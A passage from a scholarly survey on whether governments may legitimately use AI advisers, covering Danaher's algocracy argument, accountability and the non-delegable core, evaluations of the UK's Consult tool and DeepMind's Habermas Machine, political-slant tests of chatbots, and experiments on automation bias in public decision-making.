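The argument covers advisers, because Danaher includes systems that only collect and organise the information people use to make decisions. It therefore casts doubt on premise 3. A minister could keep full authority over a procedure that the public, and perhaps the minister, no longer understands.

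Danaher supports the demand for participation and understanding by rejecting the view that only results matter. That view would permit cruel treatment of a witness whenever it led to a more accurate verdict. He also thinks a state must respect its citizens as moral equals, so it may not coerce them based on a process they can't scrutinise. They need not understand every detail of a system, but they must know more than its general purpose. If a system detects tax evasion, for example, they should be able to examine the factors it uses to pick someone out.

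He gives three reasons to expect that algorithms will reduce understanding. Companies and agencies keep many of them secret. Machine-learning systems form their own rules, which their programmers often can't explain. And new software runs on top of older software, so nobody understands the whole system. He gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm puts each item wherever there is space. The workers know that the purpose is efficiency, but they can't find anything without the software.

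Danaher doubts that governments could remove these systems, because the technology is everywhere and often goes unnoticed. He also doubts that they should, because with the systems' help understaffed tax agencies can find evasion that their officials would miss, and an algorithm may treat minorities more fairly than a biased official if its designers keep the same bias out of it.

He then considers four ways to keep the systems and preserve human participation:

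| Remedy | Danaher's objection |
|---|---|
| Require human review | Reviewers can't check what no human can interpret. If the law allows only interpretable systems, citizens and judges will depend on the few experts who understand them, which is epistocracy again. |
| Enhance people's minds with drugs or implants | Modest enhancement would bring more people up to the best human level, and algorithms may be far beyond that. |
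| Let citizens record and monitor officials | Recordings supply data but no understanding of how an algorithm used it. |
| Give everyone an AI partner | People would depend on whoever built it, and might defer to it as well. |

For the last objection, he draws on chess teams that paired a human with a computer, in which top players could be worse partners than weaker ones because they overruled the computer too often. He also considers merging human minds with computers, but finds this speculative and doubts that individual moral agency would survive it. He thinks the best hope is to combine a legal right of review with some form of enhancement, but he isn't confident the enhancement will come in time.

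Danaher wrote in 2016 about systems that find patterns in large data sets. Language models have since made the AI partner cheap and common. A claimant can give a chatbot a refusal letter and ask which rule the decision rests on and what evidence might change it. If the answer is accurate, the claimant now understands the decision, much as a pupil understands a proof after a teacher explains it. Caputo wants agencies to provide such explanations themselves, in place of boilerplate letters that cite obscure criteria. Accurate explanations undermine Danaher's second premise, at least where the original procedure was already hard to follow. The explanations may not reflect how the system reached its result, though Caputo points out that officials can also give reasons that were not their real ones.

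Danaher's first premise may also be too strong. Few citizens understand how their government sets interest rates or approves medicines, and most don't regard the results as illegitimate. He replies that this reliance on experts is a compromise and that governments should reduce it where they can. A weaker premise, that a loss of public understanding counts against a procedure, would be easier to defend. The argument would then allow AI advice only where the government could show that the gain was worth that loss.

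### Reasons the public can check

Even a minister who weighs AI advice carefully and decides freely owes reasons to the people the decision binds. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* draws on an argument by Beckman, Hultin Rosenberg and Jebari about courts and administration. They argue that a decision fails a basic test of democratic legitimacy unless the authority can connect it to the relevant facts and rules in a way that the people affected can follow. This demand for *publicity* requires both that a reason exists for the particular case and that people can access it.

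A decision made with machine learning may not be based on anything the affected person did, and that person may be unable to find out what it was based on. Suppose an agency stops someone's benefit because they resemble people who committed fraud. The resemblance is a fact about a group, so it isn't a reason based on what this claimant did. If the model is opaque, the claimant also can't find out what the resemblance was.

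The publicity argument is an objection to one way of using AI advice, which is to adopt it without a reason the agency can give. A caseworker might instead treat the risk score as a prompt to check the claimant's payslips, and find undeclared income. The decision then rests on a fact about the case and a rule that both sides can read. If the caseworker simply copies the score into the file, the agency has no such reason to give, although the legal authority is the same.

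*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* proposes substitutes for individual explanations when those are impossible, including stable published principles for the system, plain-language letters for serious decisions and a predictable way to have a decision reconsidered. But it uses "legitimacy" in the sociological sense, to mean that the governed believe power is rightful. A government could win that belief with a reassuring letter that explains nothing, which would not satisfy anyone who thinks people are owed true reasons.

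Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that the duty to explain is owed to the whole community, not only to the person affected. Its reasonably competent members must be able to tell that those who govern them do so legitimately and with proper authority, so the powerful have to explain how they decide. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) says that, on Lazar's view, an explanation of a computer system used to govern must cover its decision rules, whether its training data were suitable evidence, how robust the process is, and whether it reaches the right decisions for the right reasons.

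That is a demanding standard for a minister's confidential briefing. The minister might defend Reform C in parliament with good arguments and never mention that an AI ranked it first. On Lazar's view, this seems insufficient if the ranking decided the matter, because the public would be wrong about how the government reached its decision. If the minister would have chosen C anyway, there is less to explain. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart without some record of the advice, which is a better argument for logs and audits than for publishing every briefing.

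*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* argues that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to a further wrong, the violation of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public. AI decision-makers don't seem to be bound by such duties in the relevant sense, so an argument built for human rulers may not apply to them. But a human minister does have duties to the public, and an opaque AI adviser can stop the minister from fulfilling them. Oddly, opacity would then be a clearer objection to AI advice than to direct rule by AI.

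Other scholars have catalogued ways algorithms can damage legitimacy. Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer (2022), in *Legitimacy of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, use the distinction between input, throughput and output legitimacy to identify six threats. Meijer, Grimmelikhuijsen and Bovens (2021), in *De legitimiteit van het algoritmisch bestuur*, a survey for Dutch lawyers, cover concerns ranging from discrimination to a weakened separation of powers.

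The same division shows what is wrong with premise 3. Premise 3 equates democracy with who decides, which is only one part of input legitimacy. In the example of the three benefit reforms, the decision loses input legitimacy if the supplier's default weights replace a choice that parliament should have made. It loses throughput legitimacy if the department can't reconstruct how the ranking came about, and output legitimacy if the forecasts are wrong for disabled claimants. A minister with full authority signs the decision in all three cases.

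### The non-delegable core

In *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) argue that governments may not hand over some decisions to AI, however good it becomes. They call these the *non-delegable core*, meaning public decisions that are legitimate only if a human makes them and answers for them. These are decisions that involve fundamental rights, coercive power, irreversible consequences, or moral judgement in context that nobody can fully specify in advance. Their examples include bail, welfare and child protection. In their view, a person must take part in making the decision itself, and having a supervisor review the results later is not enough.

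Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist, argued in the 1970s that computers should never make certain decisions because they lack compassion and wisdom. That argument could weaken as AI improves. Engin and colleagues leave open whether AI can judge as well as people do and base their claim on accountability. They argue that somebody must bear responsibility for a use of power, and that the public must be able to have that person punished, removed or overruled. Even an AI with a perfect record can't bear that responsibility, so a better AI would not shrink the core of decisions reserved for people. They expect it to put that core under more pressure, because people feel less able to question a system that performs well.

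They reject the argument that decisions are still human if people write the rules and the software only applies them. Decisions in the core, they argue, are the ones that rules written in advance can't settle. When software applies a principle to a situation that the people who wrote it never foresaw, those people did not make the decision. They also reject using one AI to check another, since this lengthens the chain of authorisation without ending it in a person. They concede that algorithms can be more consistent than officials and easier to inspect and challenge, but argue that this improves the output while still leaving nobody to answer for it.

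The answer about human-written rules works for a child protection case, where no statute can anticipate every family. It works less well for coercive power in general. A fixed fine for driving at 50 in a 30 zone is coercive, but the legislature can specify it completely in advance and a camera can apply it. Engin and colleagues must either remove such decisions from the core or find another reason to keep them there. They leave the exact boundary in each field to later work.

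AI may still advise on decisions within the core. A judge may read a risk assessment before deciding on bail, as long as the judge really makes the decision. The last criterion covers most of what ministers do, so an AI policy adviser will nearly always be working on decisions within the core, and the humans responsible for them must do more than approve the advice. Engin and colleagues describe oversight in several current uses as increasingly nominal. Like Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer, they worry about responsibility being lost among the people who design, buy, use and supervise a system.

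They also apply the idea to patterns that no single decision reveals, such as the combined effect of millions of decisions about which online posts to remove. This use may matter more for advisers. An AI that summarises consultation replies might give slightly more space to well-written ones. No single summary would be clearly wrong, but over several years the government would hear less from people who write badly. A person checking each summary would not notice this, so somebody has to monitor the pattern and have the power to correct it.

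### The case for using the better adviser

Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm?*, compares algorithms with the officials that governments actually have. Critics of AI advice sometimes compare it instead with an ideal official who reads everything and treats everyone alike. Real officials have biases, and their judgements are also *noisy*, meaning they vary for no good reason. Two caseworkers can read the same file and reach opposite decisions, so a claimant's result can depend on who happens to handle the case. A fixed algorithm gives the same answer to the same file. Sunstein accepts that algorithms can perpetuate discrimination, but thinks that well-built ones could reduce it.

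Caputo adds that when one of thousands of officials has a peculiar bias, a successful appeal fixes one decision and probably doesn't change how that official decides the next one, whereas a court-ordered correction to an algorithm applies to every later case. An undetected fault in an algorithm is worse for the same reason, because it also affects every case. Language models fit Sunstein's argument less well than fixed formulas do, because a new version or a reworded prompt can change the answer. A department that wants the benefit of uniformity has to keep the model version and the prompt constant.

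American law has also been fairly permissive. Congress may delegate power to an agency if the statute gives it an "intelligible principle" to follow. Coglianese and Lehr (2017), in *Regulating by Robot*, argue that machine learning fits comfortably within this doctrine. Somebody has to define the algorithm's objective mathematically, so its instructions are more precise than officials usually get. Judges have also been suspicious of delegation to private parties because they may pursue their own interests, which an algorithm does not have. If the doctrine allows an algorithm to decide, one that only advises should be even easier to justify. Caputo reports that the Supreme Court declined in 2025 to revive a stricter doctrine, although the Court does require clear authorisation from Congress for major policy choices.

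The argument about precise objectives is weaker for a language model. An official who types "rank these reforms by overall benefit" has not defined a mathematical objective, and the company that supplies the model has its own interests. Legal permission also does not fully settle whether AI advice is legitimate. Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, argue that algorithms which allocate welfare or determine legal status exercise public power, however the law classifies them. They would require the people subject to that power to authorise it through representative institutions, which could also refuse it. A system that no legislature has approved would fail their test even if it gave excellent results.

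The defenders' most serious argument is that refusing AI advice would harm some people. Suppose officials decide 100,000 benefit claims a year and get 12 per cent wrong, and an AI adviser would cut this to 8 per cent. (These figures are also invented.) A government that rejects the adviser to protect human judgement accepts 4,000 more wrong decisions a year, and some of the people affected will miss a rent payment. Engin and colleagues, who are not enthusiastic about automation, agree that a state fails the public if it declines to use a system that would materially improve people's lives.

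*The social consequences of AI delegation* makes a similar point about advice in general. AI can bring expertise to people who can't get or afford a professional, and it can improve poor decisions. So it should be judged by whether it does better than the realistic alternative, and for whom. The average would be the same whether the 8 per cent were spread evenly or fell mostly on migrants with unusual papers.

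The argument that AI gets better results is most persuasive where human officials are corrupt or incompetent, but it also needs the most care there. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) discusses a warning by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Andrew Sorota about Albania's plan to let an AI choose the winners of public contracts. They fear that citizens whose democratic institutions are failing may welcome rule by algorithm too quickly. A state that can't control its procurement officials may also struggle to control whoever runs the software.

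### Which disagreements are about facts

Evidence could settle some of these disputes. Experiments could show whether officials keep their own judgement when a good adviser makes a recommendation, and premise 2 depends heavily on the answer. Danaher expects algorithms to reduce public understanding, while Caputo thinks AI could increase it. Researchers could test this by giving citizens or committee staff the file on a real decision, with or without an AI guide, and comparing how many people in each group find the assumption that the result depends on. They can also measure error rates where there is a correct answer, such as whether a claimant's income was below the limit.

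Other questions look factual but depend on value judgments. No test can show which of the three benefit reforms an adviser should have ranked first until somebody has decided how much poverty matters compared with cost. Any study that reports "better" policy advice relies on such a decision, made either by the researchers or by the experts who graded the answers.

If an AI made better bail decisions than judges by every agreed measure and explained each one truthfully in plain language, Danaher's worry about understanding would largely disappear, but his worry about participation would remain. Engin and colleagues would still want a judge to decide, since they never claimed that AI must decide badly. The judge would sometimes jail a person whom the AI would rightly have released. Deciding how many such mistakes a society should accept in order to have someone who answers for them requires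 a value judgment.

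## Tests of the advice AI systems give

To measure an AI adviser's error rate, researchers need correct answers to compare with its output, or at least the work of a person doing the same job. Both are easier to find when the adviser sorts or summarises documents than when it recommends a policy. The UK government has run such comparisons on Consult, a tool that sorts replies to public consultations into themes. Consult scored well, but its scores are easy to misread.

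### How Consult works

The UK government runs about 600 public consultations a year, and some draw more than 100,000 responses. Normally, officials or contractors read a sample, draw up a list of themes, and then go through every response and record which themes it raises. The government's Incubator for AI built Consult to do most of this work. Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), which covers a consultation on disability benefits, describes the steps:

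1. Software groups the replies to each question by topic and proposes a list of themes.
2. The policy team reviews the list and can add, edit or remove themes.
3. A language model assigns one or more of the agreed themes to each reply.
4. A dashboard shows how often each theme came up and lets officials read the original replies.

To test the third step, the incubator had people check the themes that Consult assigned. It reports the result as an *F1 score*, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of themes match. Suppose Consult assigns themes A and B to a reply, and a reviewer thinks the right themes are A, B and C. The reviewer accepts both of Consult's themes, so its *precision* is 1. Consult found two of the reviewer's three themes, so its *recall* is 2/3. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), or 0.8 here. The evaluators average this score over all the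 replies.

In *Consult Evaluation* (2025), Makinson, Lowe and colleagues tested the tool on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. A UK government press release, *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, gives the scores for a review of water regulation.

| Consultation | Consult against humans | Humans against each other |
|---|---|---|
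| Cosmetic procedures | 0.76 | 0.81 (from an earlier evaluation) |
| Disability benefits | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Water regulation | 0.79 and 0.82 (two groups of reviewers) | 0.74 |

In the last two rows, Consult's answers match people's more closely than people's match each other's. In the benefits evaluation, this is partly because the reviewers saw Consult's themes first and then corrected them. Suppose Consult assigns themes A and B, one reviewer adds C, and another adds D. Each reviewer scores 0.8 against Consult but only 0.67 against the other. Unless reviewers make the same corrections, they usually end up closer to Consult's themes than to each other's. They may also leave a doubtful theme in place because it is already ticked. A better test would have some reviewers assign themes without seeing Consult's.

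The two benefits scores also come from different stages. In the first, pairs of reviewers checked 1,000 answers to each of 17 questions, which produced the 0.71. Policy experts then gave more feedback on the themes, and in the second stage single reviewers checked another 70,738 answers, which produced the 0.82. On replies sent through a campaign website, Consult's scores against the reviewers rose from 0.42 and 0.46 in the first stage to 0.86 in the second. Such a large jump suggests the score depends heavily on the list of themes and on who checks the answers, so it is a poor guide to how Consult will do on the next consultation.

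Consult still looks useful. Reviewers left its themes unchanged for 73 per cent of the benefits answers, and its scores were almost the same for people with and without a disability. Comparing groups like this is a good way to look for patterns that no single summary reveals, though it would not show whether Consult handles badly written replies less well. The Incubator for AI both built and evaluated the tool, but it has published the code. The incubator is testing Consult on a small number of live consultations and plans a wider release in 2027, according to its paper *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*.

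### Objections that few people raise

A system can have a high average score and still miss a rare but important objection. Suppose 10,000 people reply to a consultation on Reform C, which restricts the basic benefit to the poorest households. Forty of them point out that the income test would count money paid to carers. If Consult misses all forty, its average F1 score falls by at most 0.004. But a consultation isn't a vote, and those forty replies may be the most useful ones the minister gets.

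The incubator also checked whether Consult and the reviewers ranked the themes in the same order of frequency. In the benefits evaluation, the two rankings differed by an average of only half a place per theme. The evaluators left out themes that appeared in fewer than 5 per cent of replies, because a small change in the count can move a rare theme a long way. This makes statistical sense, but it means the check could not detect the loss of the carers' objection.

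Reviewers marked 4.5 per cent of the benefits answers as "None of the above", meaning the answers made a real point that no theme on the list covered. Incubator for AI reasonably concludes that the list omitted no common theme, but 4.5 per cent is still about 3,200 answers. Consult did not have the "None of the above" option, so it could not flag those answers itself.

In the Scottish evaluation, Consult applied the label "Other" 47 times, while the reviewers applied it 793 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed Consult's label "No Reason Given" because they judged that the person had given one. Makinson and colleagues report that some uses of "Other" were mistakes or a way to record general hostility. When the reviewers looked again, they found that Consult's first list had included most of the missing themes, which were lost when the software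 and the officials shortened it. Keeping the longer list would help, as would having a person read every reply that fits no theme.

AI models that write prose summaries also tend to neglect minority views. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, summarised opinions written by Americans. A separate model, trained on human ratings, scored how well each summary captured each opinion, from 0 to 1. On two questions, people also said whether they thought most Americans would disagree with them. The summaries represented those who said yes less well, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI changes life. The gaps are small, and the scoring model agreed only moderately with human raters, but every summarising model showed a gap in the same direction. The summaries also stopped improving once the models had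 about 100 opinions, which is a concern for consultations with thousands of replies.

*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) reports that partisan bias in AI summaries of debates comes mainly from leaving points out, and much less from misstating them. Omissions are harder to catch, because an official could check every sentence of a summary against the transcript, find no mistakes, and still not notice that a party's main argument is missing.

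### The water review

In 2025 the Independent Water Commission asked for evidence on how to regulate water in England and Wales. According to the UK government, Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. Reviewers in the other two evaluations typically took about 20 seconds per answer. At that pace, the experts could have checked about 4,000 answers in 22 hours, so they probably checked only a sample.

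The government also says that Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups 83 per cent of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55 per cent of the time. This comparison is unfair to the humans because Consult could match either group, while each group could only match the other. The F1 scores are a fairer comparison and show a smaller advantage for Consult.

The Independent Water Commission (2025) reports that 48,345 of the 50,114 responses came through four organised campaigns. It also says that its policy experts individually read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and environmental groups. They did this because the long submissions didn't follow the questionnaire, but it meant that these organisations were sure of a human reader, while a member of the public who filled in the questionnaire might not have had one.

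The choice of themes can also affect the results. For example, when the Commission asked people to choose the most important outcome for the water system, 361 of them explained an answer that was not among the options. Of these, 19 per cent mentioned nationalisation and 16 per cent mentioned safe and clean water. If officials had split nationalisation evenly into two themes, such as national and local public ownership, safe and clean water would have come first. The Scottish reviewers made a similar change when they split a theme about all legally protected characteristics into one theme for each characteristic. Publishing both the list that Consult proposed and the list that officials approved would let outsiders see how such changes affect the results.

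### The Habermas Machine

Consult counts the points people make. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine instead writes a statement that a group of people might all accept. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of the system in experiments with 5,734 people in the UK. The system was a modified version of Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, so the results are now mainly of historical interest as a measure of AI's abilities.

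The participants usually worked in groups of five. Each person privately wrote a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model then drafted many possible group statements, and a second model used each person's paragraph to predict how that person would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings like ballots and showed the group the top statements. The participants ranked these themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner. The system then used the criticisms to produce a revised set in the same way.

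To compare the system with people, the researchers randomly chose one member of each of 75 groups to act as mediator. They trained the mediators and promised them a bonus for each statement that the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the human's 44 per cent of the time. The machine's statements were longer, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers allowed for length. Outside raters found them clearer and better at capturing the majority view, but no better at including the minority view. The machine's advantage was modest, and professional mediators might have done better than these trained amateurs.

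Groups also moved closer to agreement after using the system, but not when people only read each other's opinions. A later paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), adds that the first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their support. The statements revised after the criticisms gave minority views more weight than their share of support.

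Later critics have mostly questioned the system's purpose. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the statistics but argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic debate. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's objection that Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher DeepMind named the system after, did not think discussion should be steered towards consensus. It also cites Palomo Hernández, who argues that the system's training data and its target already reflect a particular view of what deliberation is for.

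A statement can win wide support by being vague (for example, "reduce poverty at a reasonable cost"), so a minister would also need a list of the points people still disagree on and how many hold each view.

### Political slant

Officials can't check an AI's opinion on whether to raise taxes against original documents, as they can with a summary. Several tests have therefore looked for political slant. For *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, published in the Washington Post in June 2026, Schaul (2026) asked leading AI models questions written by researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford. He limited each answer to 30 words and recorded whether it gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both.

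OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 per cent of its answers, and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek did so almost as often. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides 93 per cent of the time, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Even Grok and Arya, whose makers market them as less left-wing, gave left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones.

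OpenAI said it could not reproduce the findings. Anthropic, which makes Claude, said that the test did not reflect normal use and that Claude usually has more room to give context. The word limit is a weakness of the test, since a policy briefing has space for both sides. But Gemini usually gave both sides in 30 words, so the limit can't explain all of the slant.

Presenting both sides of a question isn't always neutral. Gemini did this even when asked whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. A government that wants balanced advice has to make a political judgement about which questions deserve two sides.

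Results also depend on the method. News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) describes a test of four chatbots in which Grok's biased answers mostly leaned right. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer its political quizzes, so such quizzes may reveal little about how these models would write a briefing. University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that in early 2026 Danish researchers had models take positions on statements from election quizzes and concluded that people should not use chatbots for political advice.

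Factual errors may matter more to a government than slant. According to News Times, nearly 36 per cent of the four chatbots' answers about elections contained at least one factual error. The chatbots cited state-controlled sources in 35 per cent of answers on foreign policy, so a foreign ministry that used them could receive another government's propaganda in its briefings.

These tests used questions for the general public, so a department should also test its adviser on the department's own work. It could ask the adviser many times to rank the three benefit reforms, changing the wording but not the facts, to see how much the order depends on the wording. Only experiments with people can show whether officials would follow such a ranking.

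### Comparing AI recommendations with experts

A department could have AI systems and experienced civil servants write advice on the same problem, then ask other experts to grade the results without knowing who wrote what. The Habermas Machine experiments suggest that the human writers should be professionals and that researchers should account for length, because people tend to rate longer statements differently. Both sides should also have the same documents, or the test will partly measure who had better access to information.

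Even then, the graders might reward good writing over good judgement, and their grades would still reflect their own values. Forecasts are easier to score. If the adviser predicts that Reform C will reduce poverty by a certain amount, the department can check the prediction a few years later. It will never know how accurate the forecasts for Reforms A and B were, because it didn't adopt those reforms. The comparison therefore has to cover many decisions, and by the time the results arrive, the department will probably be using a different model.

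### When machines write the replies

Even an accurate summary of public comments can mislead if the comments are fake. In *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) point out that agencies already struggle to find useful information in huge numbers of comments, many of them duplicates. Language models make the problem worse because they can cheaply write thousands of comments that all look different.

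Suppose 2,000 people reply to a consultation, with 600 mentioning safety and 400 mentioning cost. Someone then submits 500 machine-written replies about cost, which makes it the top theme, appearing in 900 of 2,500 replies. Consult could sort every reply correctly and get a perfect F1 score, but the minister would still get a false picture of public opinion.

A ban on AI-written replies would be hard to enforce and would hurt people who use AI because they find writing difficult or are not fluent in the language. Campaigns are also legitimate when real people choose to take part. The aim should be to stop one person from posing as hundreds, and there are several partial remedies:

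- **Check identities.** The government could verify that a different person stands behind each reply. This would make large-scale fraud harder, but it might deter people who need anonymity, such as whistleblowers.
- **Limit and structure participation.** Enríquez and colleagues describe online platforms that restrict how often people can comment and make them engage with others' views before adding their own. A limit on comments only works if people can't easily open new accounts.
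- **Report campaigns separately.** The Independent Water Commission dealt separately with campaign replies that did not match its questions, and noted where campaigns had greatly increased the number of answers. This helps with open campaigns but not with disguised ones.
- **Invite a random sample.** Tessler and colleagues used random selection to recruit a representative group for a virtual citizens' assembly. Fake participants can't volunteer for such a group, though the people invited could still use AI to write their contributions.

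Governments could also stop treating the number of replies to a consultation as a measure of public support. They could use consultations to collect reasons and evidence, and survey random samples of people to find out how many hold each view. Flooding a consultation with replies would then have less influence, although it could still bury a good argument under thousands of poor ones.

### Checking the advice and relying on it

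A good test score does not show whether anyone will check the advice in everyday use. In the benefits evaluation, reviewers typically spent 19 seconds on an answer and usually changed nothing. Consult may have been right, or the reviewers may have accepted its answers too readily, and the F1 score would be high either way. The Scottish reviewers wanted to stop checking every reply once they had more confidence in the tool. If officials check less as scores improve, errors that the tests missed will be more likely to reach a minister.

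Measures of accuracy such as the F1 score also can't be used to determine whether a government is entitled to rely on the advice. Someone who writes to explain what losing a disability benefit would mean for them may reasonably expect a person to read what they wrote, and whether the government owes them that is a question about democracy.

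## Experiments on how people use AI advice

The evaluation of Consult could not show whether the people who checked its themes agreed with the tool or deferred to it. Researchers can tell the difference by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they reject the bad advice. Such experiments test whether people who are free to reject bad advice will do so, as almost every proposal for an AI adviser assumes.

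People can misuse AI advice in several ways. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine too readily. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is right. *Selective adherence* is the tendency to follow advice only when it fits one's prior beliefs. A remedy for one can make another worse. For example, telling officials that AI makes mistakes might reduce automation bias but increase algorithm aversion.

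Most of the experiments used risk scores or simple predictions, and many predate 2025, so they are a poor guide to how accurate AI is now. Rystrøm and colleagues warn that the findings may not hold for language models. The experiments are more useful for understanding the people who receive the advice.

### Do people follow advice that is wrong?

Researchers first studied automation bias in settings such as aviation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms of it, overlooking problems that the system fails to flag and acting on its incorrect advice. An official reading an AI briefing could miss an objection that the briefing left out, or choose a reform because the AI wrongly ranked it first. The report also finds evidence of automation bias with newer AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, but the strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface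 and whether users are accountable for the result.

Results from experiments in public administration are less uniform. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants received a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, and other evidence that contradicted it. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. In the first experiment, with 605 people, the algorithm's prediction was no more influential than the expert's. This is evidence against a special deference to machines, but it doesn't show that people resist bad advice, because they might follow a mistaken expert just as readily.

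The second experiment, with 904 people, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants, who did not show this pattern. It took place soon after a Dutch scandal over a discriminatory algorithm, which may have made the civil servants more careful. If so, it isn't clear how long the effect would last.

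Dutch police officers were selective in a different way, trusting and following recommendations that matched their own intuitive judgement. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, showed them recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system and found that explaining the recommendations made no difference to the officers' trust. Such officers might catch a faulty system's mistakes when their instincts are good, but they won't let a fair system correct their prejudices.

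Algorithm aversion can also be more common than automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at the US Army's academy at West Point. The public followed incorrect advice in 9 per cent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 per cent. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. Such comparisons depend partly on how often the advice is correct, since people can reject correct advice only when they receive it.

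Real caseworkers may ignore most risk scores. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied verbatim transcripts of discussions in which caseworkers decided whether to intervene in families. The caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range and paid attention to extreme ones. This makes some sense, since a middling score gives them little information. But an error that moves a family from the middle to the top of the scale could then affect the decision far more than an equally large error within the middle.

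### Supervising a discriminatory AI

In 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany could stop an AI from discriminating if they knew that it might. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment.

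The researchers first had 528 other people add up numbers and play a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. They used the results to train simple prediction models. A "generic" model used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. A "fair" model left out both. Each professional then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to, either alone or with the help of one of the models. Their pay depended on how a chosen applicant had performed. The researchers told those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

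The professionals were equally likely to follow either model, and they didn't follow either one often. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points better than the other's, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the model.

Their choices still changed. Without AI, they favoured women over men. With the fair model this preference disappeared, and with the generic model they favoured men. The fair model did not remove their nationality bias, though. So people can reject many recommendations and still be influenced by a system's slant. A small push in the same direction over hundreds of decisions is enough to change who gets the jobs, even if no single choice looks like obedience.

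Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals overrode the fair model partly to suit their own preferences. The evidence for this is mixed. In their statistical test, personal preferences influenced choices about as much with either model as without one, so the models neither suppressed nor amplified the professionals' biases. The European Commission (2025) concluded more broadly that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

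The choices were artificial and the stakes low, but in the interviews that followed, participants saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. This problem could be worse in a real workplace, where an official who thinks an AI adviser is unfair may follow it because the department chose it.

### Better predictions and worse decisions

Accurate advice can still change a decision in a way nobody intended. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tested this with 2,140 Americans recruited online in 2020. About half considered whether to release criminal defendants before trial, and the rest considered applications for government home improvement loans. Both decisions involve more than risk, because pretrial detention takes away a person's liberty and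 the loans are meant to help people who can't borrow cheaply from a bank.

Green and Chen showed some participants a machine-learning risk score, given as a percentage with no recommendation, and showed others no score. Within each group, some people estimated the risk and others made the decision. A score can change both how risky people think someone is and how much weight they give to risk. Earlier studies had mixed up these two effects, and this design let Green and Chen separate them.

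In the loans experiment, the score made people's predictions more accurate and lowered their average estimate of the risk of default from 38.5 to 24.3 per cent. Yet the rejection rate stayed almost the same, at 22.1 per cent without the score and 23.1 per cent with it, although people should have approved many more loans if they had weighed risk as before. The score had made them less willing to accept a given level of risk. Green and Chen simulated what would have happened if the score had changed only the estimates, and calculated that the added caution reduced government aid by 8.3 per cent.

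In the pretrial experiment, the score made people respond more strongly to increases in risk. By the same kind of comparison, this raised the racial disparity in detention by 1.9 per cent. The overall detention rate fell from 44.5 to 42.1 per cent, so a report that gave only average results would have made the tool look successful.

The participants were not officials, and judges might behave differently. But the machine changed participants' priorities without their having to defer to it, and a right to reject advice doesn't prevent that kind of influence on policy. A briefing on the three benefit reforms might affect a minister similarly if it forecast the cost of each to the nearest million but described the hardship in a paragraph.

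### A randomised trial in a Wisconsin court

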